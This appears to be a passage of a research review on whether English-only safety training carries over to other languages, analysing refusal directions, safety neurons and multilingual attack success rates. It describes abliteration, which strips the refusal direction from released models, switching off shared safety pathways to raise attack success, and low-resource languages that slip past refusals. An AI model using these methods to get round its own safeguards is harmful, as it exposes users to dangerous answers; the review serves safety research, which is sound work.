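| DPO | All 23 languages | 8.0 | about 10 |
| RLOO | English only | 9.0 | about 7 |
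| RLOO | All 23 languages | 16.0 | about 16 |

When Dang and colleagues used DPO on English data, the model's English answers clearly improved, but its answers in other languages barely changed. The margin across those 22 languages was 2.0 points, which could be chance because the test had 200 prompts per language. Li and colleagues had used the same method on the same model and reduced toxicity by more than half across 17 languages. How well English training transfers seems to depend on the behavior being taught, although Li and colleagues also allowed up to 20 passes through their data, while Dang and colleagues made two.

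In the 22 other languages, English-only training recovered about a fifth of the full mixture's improvement in general quality with DPO and a little under half with RLOO, using the same amount of data. Dang and colleagues suggest that RLOO transfers better because the model learns from new answers it generates itself. The English margins are too imprecise for a similar comparison, since each comes from only 200 prompts and could easily be off by 10 points.

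These shares may understate how well English preferences transfer. For each prompt outside English, one model answered directly in the prompt's language, while another answered in English and software translated the result. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Training on all 23 languages therefore also taught Aya to avoid text that sounds translated, which training on English data could not do. Multilingual safety data would not necessarily have this advantage over English data.

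Adding a few languages helped even in languages still missing from the data. Dang and colleagues made a third set with the same total number of prompts, split among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. In the 18 languages not included, RLOO's margin was 19.4 points, compared with about 7 in the 22 languages missing from the English-only data. DPO's margin rose only from 2.0 to 3.8. RLOO may have improved because examples in several languages make it harder for a model to tie what it learns to English wording.

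### Letting an English reward model judge other languages

Developers with only English labels can still train a chatbot in other languages. For example, they can train a reward model on English preferences and use it to score answers the chatbot writes in Spanish. The chatbot then gets feedback on its Spanish, which English-only DPO doesn't provide.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Reuse Your Rewards* on summaries in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. They used a reward model trained on one language to improve a model in another, either through reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. People and larger language models then compared the results with answers from a version that had only supervised fine-tuning.

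Using a reward model from another language worked consistently. In the best cases, people preferred the improved answers more than 70% of the time. These reward models sometimes did better than ones trained in the target language. Across the 30 pairs of different languages in the summary task, they had an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.5% for new reward models trained on translated preference data. English was most often the best source language.

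Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns quirks of its training language, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain certain words. A chatbot writing in that language could exploit those quirks to get a high score without writing a better answer, but one writing in another language would rarely use those words. Their evidence is weak. Word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models were used in their own language, and 63% when they were used in another.

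A second paper, *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reports similar results for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers had the model write answers in four languages other than English, labeled them with either an English reward model or one for the target language, and trained the model on them with DPO. The English reward model did as well as the target-language one in Chinese and better in the other three languages. In Spanish, it raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points.

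Neither paper measured refusals. The results suggest that English labels could supervise safety in Spanish if the reward model can detect harmful Spanish answers, but they may not work for Hausa. Wu and colleagues tested only fairly high-resource languages, and Shen and colleagues' reward model was no better than chance in low-resource ones. It was based on Llama 2, so one based on a current model might do much better.

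Wu and colleagues also relied on supervised fine-tuning data in the target language. When they replaced it with translations, the fine-tuned model became considerably worse, partly because the translated examples differed in style from the originals. Reinforcement learning made up for most of this decline, except in a few runs that broke down.

### Newer models and models that reason

More recent experiments suggest that refusals transfer better. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the refusals from released models and found that DPO on English examples alone restored most of the lost safety, even in the lower-resource languages they tested. But the original models had already had safety training, perhaps in several languages, and restoring a behavior may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

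Other recent work trains models on more than one language. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned open models on multilingual safety data and found that safety improved almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those included. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports attack success rates for models trained only on high-resource languages. On a multilingual version of AdvBench, the rate was 1.16% for Gemma 2 9B and 5.88% for Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3 8B's rate on MultiJail was 23.39%. A single test can therefore make transfer look much more complete than it is.

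Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might transfer safety differently. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. In one example, the o1 model decodes a request written in a simple cipher, recognizes that the request breaks the rules and refuses. A model that could do the same with Hausa, working out what a request means and then applying rules it learned in English, might need few or no safety labels in Hausa.

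OpenAI says this training generalizes strongly to safety situations outside the training data, but its announcement gives no results for requests in languages other than English. The cipher example is also easier than a Hausa request in one respect, because the decoded message is in English, where models usually have the most safety data.

The language of the reasoning used in training could also limit transfer. BlueDot's blog post *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* compares safety training on English reasoning with training on translated reasoning. The writer argues that a model trained only on English reasoning may have trouble when it reasons in the language of the request, because it never practiced applying the safety rules in that language. Translating the training reasoning would remove this mismatch and might also make the model less dependent on English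 phrasing. The writer says the post's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

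## What inside a model carries refusal from one language to another?

Training experiments can show that English labels changed a model's behavior in Korean, but not how. To find out how, researchers study the numbers the model computes between receiving a request and writing an answer. If the model uses the same internal parts to refuse in both languages, English training that changes those parts should also affect refusal in Korean.

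### Activations, neurons and the refusal direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives, and the model uses the final list to choose the next token.

A neuron, in the sense most of these studies use, is a small unit inside a layer. It responds to a pattern in the current activations and adds its own fixed list of numbers to them. The neurons in a layer together add

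$$
\sum_j a_j v_j
$$

where *a_j* is how strongly neuron *j* responds and *v_j* is the fixed list it adds. By comparing *v_j* with the model's vocabulary, researchers can see which words the neuron makes more likely.

Other properties are spread over many neurons. To find them, researchers treat the list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that have a meaning. The refusal direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

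$$
r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}
$$

Each *μ* is an average over many requests at the same layer and the same position in the text. Researchers can calculate *r* separately for each language and compare the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. They can also score a single request by how far its activations lie along the direction.

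The direction helps cause refusals. When researchers shift a model's activations further along it, the model refuses more often, even when the request is harmless.

### Neurons that promote toxic words in many languages

Li and colleagues, whose English-only DPO made several models less toxic in 17 languages, examined mGPT's neurons to find out why. They trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic English comments from the model's activations. Of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, they took the 100 whose *v_j* best matched what the classifier had learned, then kept the 36 that were active when the model continued English prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

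The search used only English, but many of these neurons promote words in several languages. One raises the probability of sexual words in languages including English, Spanish, Russian and French. Another promotes fragments of words such as "propaganda" in both English and Russian. The neurons were also active on toxic prompts in many other languages.

When the researchers damped all 36 neurons, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Amplifying four of them made the model continue harmless openings in Chinese, French and Spanish with obscene text.

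English DPO lowered the average activation of the same neurons in every language. This suggests that the training transfers because these neurons are shared across many languages, so reducing their activation with English examples makes the model's text less toxic in all of them.

That is probably only part of the explanation. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which researchers set the toxic neurons in several pretrained models to their post-DPO levels and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Strongly damping a neuron shows what it can do, but DPO may change that neuron much less and reduce toxicity mostly through changes elsewhere in the model. The two studies identified toxic neurons in different ways, and Li and colleagues analyzed neurons only in mGPT, where these neurons could account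 for a larger share of the drop.

### Predicting where English training will work

If the transfer depends on shared neurons, it should be strongest in languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval. They recorded mGPT's activations for 200 toxic prompts, each translated into every language tested. For each Italian prompt, for example, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar activations was its translation. They did this at every layer and averaged the accuracy across layers.

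Languages with higher retrieval accuracy also had larger drops in toxicity after English DPO. The correlation was 0.73, so retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in those drops between languages (r² = 0.53). A developer could use retrieval accuracy to guess where English training will work, and measuring it requires only translated sentences, not safety labels in each language.

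The correlation doesn't prove that similar representations cause the transfer. The Romance and Germanic languages, where toxicity fell most, form a high-accuracy cluster, and they also resemble English in script, vocabulary and word order. A handful of language groups may therefore produce much of the correlation. Li and colleagues report similar findings for Llama 2 and a larger BLOOM model.

### A refusal direction that languages share

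Toxic neurons affect which words a model writes, but to refuse, a model must also respond to what a request asks for. The best-known evidence on how models do this across languages comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The harmful prompts came from three English safety collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For each language, they calculated the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested on 572 other harmful prompts.

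The team intervened on the English direction inside models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and this changed refusals in the other languages. The effect was large in every "safety-aligned" language, the paper's term for one in which the models normally refuse reliably. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one.

Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B had the opposite effect, cutting compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, compliance fell from about 57% to 28%. The team measured only harmful requests, so they tested whether the model can be made to refuse in a language, not whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

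The refusal directions for different languages were also roughly parallel, yet models refuse less in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest that outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap more, so the signal to refuse is weaker. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are more distinct.

| Model | Complied in English | Complied in German | Complied in Yoruba | Separation in English | Separation in German | Separation in Yoruba |
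|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Harmful and harmless requests are furthest apart in English, but this separation doesn't predict safety very well. In Llama and Qwen, the two groups are further apart in Yoruba than in German, although both models are far less safe in Yoruba. The groups can be well separated without being separated along the direction that triggers refusals, and the silhouette score doesn't measure separation along that direction.

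Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

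Belarusian behaved much like the languages in the original study, and its refusal direction was similar to the English one. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect on refusals, even in their own languages. At the layer where the English direction works best, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers later, and the Tajik direction did so several layers earlier.

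The Bashkir and Tajik directions probably failed because Qwen refused only about one in ten harmful requests in either language, which left very little refusal to measure. Their failure therefore doesn't show that those languages have refusal mechanisms of their own. The English direction still roughly halved compliance in both languages, so Qwen evidently can refuse requests written in Bashkir, even though they rarely trigger a refusal.

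These results come from a single model and rely on machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the target languages. Compliance here means any answer the judge didn't count as a refusal, so some of it may be confused text.

### Four African languages

The strongest evidence against a universal direction comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published in August 2026. Its dataset, LoDNA, has harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts and then wrote a localized version of each. The researchers tested Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

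They calculated how far harmful prompts in each language move a model's activations along the English refusal direction, compared with harmful prompts in English:

$$
\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{language}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%
$$

Here *r* is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on safe prompts, and the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the language shift activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A value of 0% means they cause no shift along that direction, and a negative value means the shift goes the opposite way.

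For translated Swahili prompts in Llama, the retained component is 4.73 / 17.32, or 27%. The cosine similarity between the Swahili and English directions is 0.46. The Swahili shift is therefore about 59% as long as the English one and points only partly the same way.

Swahili in Llama was the exception. The other 11 combinations of model and language all stayed below 10%, and six were negative:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
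|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | -0.6% | -7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | -7.4% | -1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | -1.2% | 1.0% | -1.1% | 8.6% |

Localizing the prompts made little difference. Within each language, the directions for translated and localized prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and for Swahili in Llama, localizing changed the retained component only from 27.3% to 27.7%. Local references therefore don't seem to cause the weak link to English.

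The evidence is correlational because the researchers observed activations without changing them. A low retained component could cause a model to answer harmful requests, or poor comprehension could cause both. Comprehension was a problem, since native speakers who read the models' outputs found repetition, switching into other languages and, in Amharic, corrupted script. But they also found a grammatical, coherent and harmful Swahili answer from Mistral, which poor comprehension does not easily explain.

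The study also has no attack success rate, because the researchers didn't trust judge models in these languages. Instead, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. This probability averaged about 1%, but it can't be read as a refusal rate because it misses refusals that are worded differently or in an unexpected language.

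The probabilities also don't follow the geometry closely. Averaged over the models, they were highest in Hausa, at 3.6% for translated prompts, although *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* describes Hausa as having the weakest transfer. In Swahili they were 0.2%. The retained component may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model refuses.

### Shared safety neurons and pathways

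In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for individual parts of a model that support refusals in more than one language. They identified safety neurons by comparing which neurons mattered for harmful requests and which for ordinary ones, and called a neuron shared if it was a safety neuron in both English and another language. These neurons are in the attention parts of the model, which move information between tokens, so they are a different kind of unit from the toxic neurons in mGPT.

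*Who Bridges Safety?* extends the idea from single neurons to pathways, which are links between safety neurons in neighboring layers. Both teams switched off the shared parts to see whether attack success rates rose, and compared the result with switching off the same number of random parts. The table gives average rates outside English on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench:

| What the team switched off | Model | Nothing switched off | Random parts | Shared parts |
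|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Qwen3 8B | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Pathways | Qwen3 8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |
| Pathways | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |

Random parts made almost no difference, so the shared parts do support refusals outside English. The pattern was similar on MultiJail. Qwen's starting rates differ greatly between the two studies, so the increases are easier to compare within a study than between them.

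It is less clear how much of a model's safety depends on the shared parts. Zhang and colleagues describe the damage from switching off the shared neurons as comparable to that from switching off all of a language's safety neurons, but their figures don't support this. Switching off all of a language's safety neurons raised the AdvBench-x rate by 25.9 points for Qwen and 36.8 for Llama, averaged over all tested languages including English. Switching off only the shared neurons raised it by 9.5 and 6.3 points outside English. Qwen did worse when it lost only the shared safety pathways (91.7%) than when it lost all of a language's safety pathways (82.7%), which suggests that the parts interact and that the damage doesn't depend only on how many are lost.

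Both teams then trained only these small parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues updated the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the parameters, with 802 English examples and their translations into several languages. They also tried English examples alone, which gives a rare direct comparison of English-only and multilingual data. The rates are again averages that include English:

| Model | Test | Before | English data only | Several languages | Several languages, random neurons |
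|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 13.1% |

Training on English data alone gave Llama a recovered share of 0.77 on AdvBench-x and 0.70 on MultiJail. The shares were 0.23 and -0.17 for Qwen, and both were well below zero for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety learned in English doesn't transfer to other languages unless they are added to the training. Llama's results don't fit that conclusion, and it doesn't explain why training Gemma on English refusals raised its attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 7.8% to 42.9%. Failed transfer should leave the rate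 in other languages about the same, so the training may have damaged the model more generally. The multilingual training set may also have been larger than the English one, which would lower the recovered shares.

The last column is a check on whether the choice of neurons matters. For Llama, training random neurons on the multilingual data achieved 83% of the improvement on AdvBench-x, so most of the gain there came from the data. For Qwen on MultiJail, training random neurons produced almost no improvement. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports similarly mixed results. Training random pathways reduced Llama's rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the chosen pathways. Qwen's rate barely moved from 28.1% with random pathways but fell to 8.3% with the chosen ones.

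Training pathways worked slightly better than training shared neurons. For Gemma, the average attack success rate on MultiJail was 2.3% with pathways and 3.3% with neurons. For Llama, it was 4.6% with pathways and 5.3% with neurons. These small differences are weak evidence for either account of the mechanism.

Stronger evidence for a shared mechanism comes from languages left out of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, Llama's attack success rate in Bengali still fell to 12.8% on AdvBench-x and 15.2% on MultiJail. It started at about 66% on one test and 73% on the other, but two of the paper's tables disagree about which is which. With pathways, Gemma's average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9% across five languages, each left out in turn. But the training data included several other languages, so these results show transfer from multilingual data, not from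 English alone.

### Do the findings conflict?

A universal refusal direction seems incompatible with a retained component near zero. Part of the disagreement disappears once the measures are compared closely.

To isolate refusal, Wang and colleagues calculated each direction after dropping the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. Their directions therefore describe what happens inside a model when it is likely to refuse. The LoDNA study describes no such filter, and its averages include harmful prompts in languages where the models seldom refuse. A model could use the same direction whenever it refuses, whatever the language, but rarely use it in Hausa because it rarely refuses there.

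Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, show how that could happen. They extended the 2025 prompts to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

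The researchers calculated one direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored every request along it. They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where chance would give 0.5. The rate was above 0.85 in most languages. Even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above chance, including in languages where the models usually failed to refuse.

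But harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower than those in English or German. They still ranked above the harmless ones, though fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests even when the retained component is low. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless requests score about 0 in every language, harmful English requests score about 10, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful Swahili requests all score about 3, the retained component is 30%. The scores separate harmful from harmless Swahili requests perfectly, but the model refuses none of the harmful ones. On this account, English and Swahili share a direction, but harmful Swahili requests don't move the activations far enough along it to trigger refusal. Swahili in Llama, where the retained component is 27%, could be such a case.

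The zero and negative values are harder to reconcile. In the LoDNA study, harmful Swahili prompts in Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower along the English direction, on average, than safe ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Swahili requests usually scored higher than harmless ones in a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size. Layer choice is unlikely to explain this, since one study used layer 15 and the other layer 16. The disagreement more likely comes from the prompts, which differed, or from the direction, which Aziz and colleagues pooled from ten languages instead of taking it from English alone. Neither team tested the other's prompts.

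Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence that some signal is present, because they also intervened on it. They built a classifier from the high-resource directions, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and strengthened the refusal signal only when the classifier labeled a request harmful. The average refusal rate in the six languages rose to 67.2% for harmful requests, but only from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

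The classifiers may be detecting the topic of a request rather than whether the model recognizes it as harmful. The harmful prompts came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so they also differ in topic. A direction that responds to topics such as weapons or fraud would separate them well. Harmless requests on the same topics would be a harder test. The classifiers also carried over unevenly to other tests. On MultiJail and the Indonesian test IndoSafety, the best ones for Gemma reached balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90, while a Llama classifier adjusted with one example per class reached only 0.77 and 0.71 (chance is 0.5).

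The failures that remained after the intervention had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labeled harmful but the model still didn't refuse, even with a stronger signal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two types. So a model may fail to refuse in a low-resource language because the signal of harm is hard to detect, is too weak, or doesn't produce a refusal even when it is strong.

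All the studies of refusal directions used released models, whose safety training may have included several languages. Meta, for example, tuned Llama 3 for safety in eight languages. A shared direction shows that refusals in different languages depend on some of the same mechanisms, but it doesn't show that English labels alone created those mechanisms. Li and colleagues compared neurons before and after English-only training, but they studied toxic text, not refusals. To run a similar test for refusals, researchers could take a model without safety training, train it only on English refusals, and measure how its activations for harmful Swahili requests change.

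## Do larger models carry English safety training over better than small ones?

There are good reasons to think size could either help or hurt. A larger model may link its languages more closely, so that a rule it learns in English also applies in Slovenian. But it also understands harmful requests in Slovenian that a small model might not understand, and it can write better answers to them.

### What size might change

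The evidence that larger models link languages more closely comes mostly from tests of knowledge. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) measures how well knowledge transfers between languages, and larger models did better in every family it covered. The gains shrank as the models grew, and they were clear for films and sports but small for music, where small models already did well.

Accuracy can exaggerate the effect of size on transfer, because a larger model usually knows more in every language. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) compares a model's accuracy in a language with its accuracy in the language it is transferring from. On that measure, Google's Gemma 3 models improved much more slowly with size than they did on accuracy alone. Four models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters already kept 50% to 80% of their accuracy when the language changed. *Language-Specific Latent Process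 Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models, such as Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B, were more accurate than smaller ones but gave less consistent answers across languages.

Closer links between languages may not make a model refuse harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues showed that a model's activations can separate harmful from harmless requests in a low-resource language even when the model often fails to refuse the harmful ones.

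The worry about larger models is that they may understand harmful requests that small models don't. Nawal and colleagues found that their four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. When the models understood a request in those languages, they gave harmful answers about as often as to the same requests in English (71.0% and 67.9%). When they didn't understand it, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. The small models were therefore safer in these languages mainly because they understood less. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) likewise attributes low attack success rates in languages such as Swahili to a lack of ability, not to refusals.

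The two effects can change the attack success rate in opposite directions. If a small model understands half of the harmful requests in a language and answers 20% of those harmfully, its attack success rate is 10%. A larger model that understands 95% and answers 12% of those harmfully has a higher rate, 11.4%, even though it refuses a larger share of the requests it understands.

### The same English training at two sizes

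*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* provides the most direct comparison. It trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on RefusEU, a dataset it introduced that covers 12 European languages. Six are high-resource (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese). The other six (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) have less text, but still far more than Hausa or Somali.

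Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each language rather than translating them. The researchers kept only the requests that two safety classifiers both labeled unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a refusal for each request, and a copy of the model altered to stop refusing wrote a harmful answer. The two responses could serve as a DPO pair, with the refusal marked as better. This produced 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language, across 14 categories of harm.

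The researchers started from released Llama models that other developers had altered to stop them from refusing. The method, known as abliteration, finds the refusal direction and removes it from the model's computation. The altered models answered well over half of the harmful requests harmfully. The researchers then ran DPO on four different training sets. The table gives average attack success rates for each group of six languages:

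| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

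English-only training removed most of the harmful answers at both sizes. After training, the 70B model was slightly safer than the 8B model in the high-resource languages, but in the lower-resource ones its attack success rate was almost three times the 8B model's.

With the set of all twelve languages as the comparison, the recovered share in the lower-resource languages is:

$$
\text{8B: } \frac{58.99 - 3.29}{58.99 - 5.98} = \frac{55.70}{53.01} \approx 105\%
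\qquad
\text{70B: } \frac{68.69 - 9.06}{68.69 - 0.77} = \frac{59.63}{67.92} \approx 88\%
$$

English data therefore did slightly more for the small model than the full multilingual set did, while the large model missed about an eighth of the available gain. Breaking the result down by language shows where it fell short:

| Language | 8B, English only | 8B, all languages | 8B recovered share | 70B, English only | 70B, all languages | 70B recovered share |
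|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.04% | 5.80% | 105% | 2.12% | 0.55% | 98% |
| Czech | 2.41% | 3.22% | 101% | 3.19% | 0.47% | 96% |
| Slovak | 3.63% | 9.23% | 111% | 13.54% | 0.71% | 82% |
| Slovenian | 2.09% | 1.82% | 100% | 19.80% | 1.47% | 74% |
| Lithuanian | 3.41% | 6.94% | 110% | 8.21% | 0.29% | 84% |
| Latvian | 6.16% | 8.89% | 106% | 7.50% | 1.13% | 89% |

After English-only training, the two models had similar rates in Polish, Czech and Latvian. Slovak and Slovenian account for most of the difference in the averages. With 1,400 requests per language, the sampling error in Slovenian is about 2 points for the 70B model and less than 1 point for the 8B model, so chance variation in the requests does not explain the gap there. But each rate comes from a single training run, and another run could give a different result.

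The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough to ensure safety in other languages, which fits the 70B model better than the 8B one. It also describes the full set of languages as the best training data at both sizes. But the 8B model did better with English alone, averaging 2.52% over all 12 languages, compared with 3.52% with the full set.

### Was the multilingual comparison fair?

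The twelve-language training set was twelve times as large as the English one, so the recovered shares mix the effect of language with the effect of quantity. The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same number of pairs each time, which allows a fairer comparison for that model. When they trained and tested it in the same lower-resource language, its attack success rate averaged 4.05%. Measured against that figure, the recovered share is 101%, so English pairs worked about as well for the 8B model as the same number of pairs in the tested language.

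There are no such runs for the 70B model. Training it on the six high-resource languages lowered its attack success rate in the lower-resource ones from 9.06% to 5.18%. That is almost half of the improvement from English-only to all-language training, with no data in the languages tested. The larger quantity of data or the wider range of languages could have caused this. A 70B model trained on only 2,889 Slovenian pairs might therefore have an attack success rate above 1.47% in Slovenian, which would raise the recovered share above 74%.

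The quality of the added data also varied. A researcher read machine translations of 100 examples per language and judged nearly all the requests dangerous and all the refusals valid. But the answers marked as worse were dangerous in only 57% of the German examples and 63% of the French and Latvian ones, compared with 93% in English. This could help explain why the extra languages did little for the 8B model, although the 70B model benefited a great deal from the same data.

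The basic result still holds because it doesn't depend on the multilingual runs. After both models were trained on the same English data, the attack success rate in the lower-resource languages fell by 94% for the 8B model and by 87% for the 70B model.

### Training on one language at a time

The single-language runs also show how unusual English was. This table gives the 8B model's average attack success rate in the 11 languages other than the one used for training:

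| Training language | Average rate in the other 11 |
|---|---|
| English | 2.7% |
| French | 3.7% |
| German | 6.2% |
| Polish | 8.6% |
| Czech | 8.9% |
| Spanish | 8.9% |
| Italian | 11.4% |
| Slovenian | 11.6% |
| Slovak | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 22.0% |

Safety training transferred much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. After training on English, the model answered 6.16% of the Latvian requests harmfully, but after training on Latvian it answered 35% of the English ones harmfully. This may be because most of the model's pretraining text was English, so training in English affects more of what it learned. The original Llama model was probably also trained on more refusals in English than in any other language, and English DPO may simply have restored that behavior.

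The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that safety transfers better between related languages. Spanish and Portuguese fit it, with rates of about 2% in either direction, and Czech and Polish fit it reasonably well, at 3.9% and 5.6%. But training on Portuguese left a rate of 13.9% in Italian, and training on Slovak left 17.1% in Slovenian. Training on English left a lower rate in Slovenian than training on any Slavic language except Slovenian itself.

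### A refusal in the wrong language

After English-only training, the 8B model answered requests in lower-resource languages in the same language only about half the time, and Slovak requests in Slovak 23.4% of the time. The paper doesn't report which languages it used instead, but it probably used mostly English. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request.

This could make the small model look safer than it is, because a refusal in English counts as safe even if the model has not learned to refuse in Slovak. The researchers also report that forcing small models to answer in the language of the request can make them less safe.

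In the worst case, if all of the 8B model's harmful answers were in the language of the request, they would make up about 7.7% of its answers in those languages on average, compared with 9.1% for the 70B model. In Slovak, the 8B model would be slightly worse, at 15.5% compared with 13.6%. Language switching could therefore explain most of the small model's advantage, though the true effect is probably smaller because some of its harmful answers may have been in English.

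The single-language runs give some support to this explanation. The table shows the 8B model's results in the six lower-resource languages after training on each high-resource one:

| Training language | Answers in the language of the request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 13% | 7.7% |
| French | 16% | 3.5% |
| Spanish | 44% | 11.8% |
| English | 49% | 3.3% |
| Portuguese | 77% | 16.9% |
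| Italian | 83% | 14.5% |

Except after English training, the model was generally less safe the more often it replied in the language of the request. English-trained models were safer than this pattern predicts, so language switching probably doesn't explain all of their safety. The pattern also does not hold after Lithuanian training, when the model answered only 5.4% of Polish requests in Polish but gave harmful answers to 20.3% of Polish requests.

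### Did the small model still do harmless tasks?

The training pairs contained only harmful requests, and the preferred answer was always a refusal, so the models saw no examples of when not to refuse. The researchers did not report how often the models refused harmless requests. The closest measure is a test of 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it did the task.

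After English-only training, the 8B model's average grade in the lower-resource languages fell from 2.05 to 1.14, close to the minimum, while the 70B model's fell from 4.15 to 3.48. The 8B model still scored 4.37 in English. Its scores on a general knowledge test in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian barely changed, so it had not lost its knowledge.

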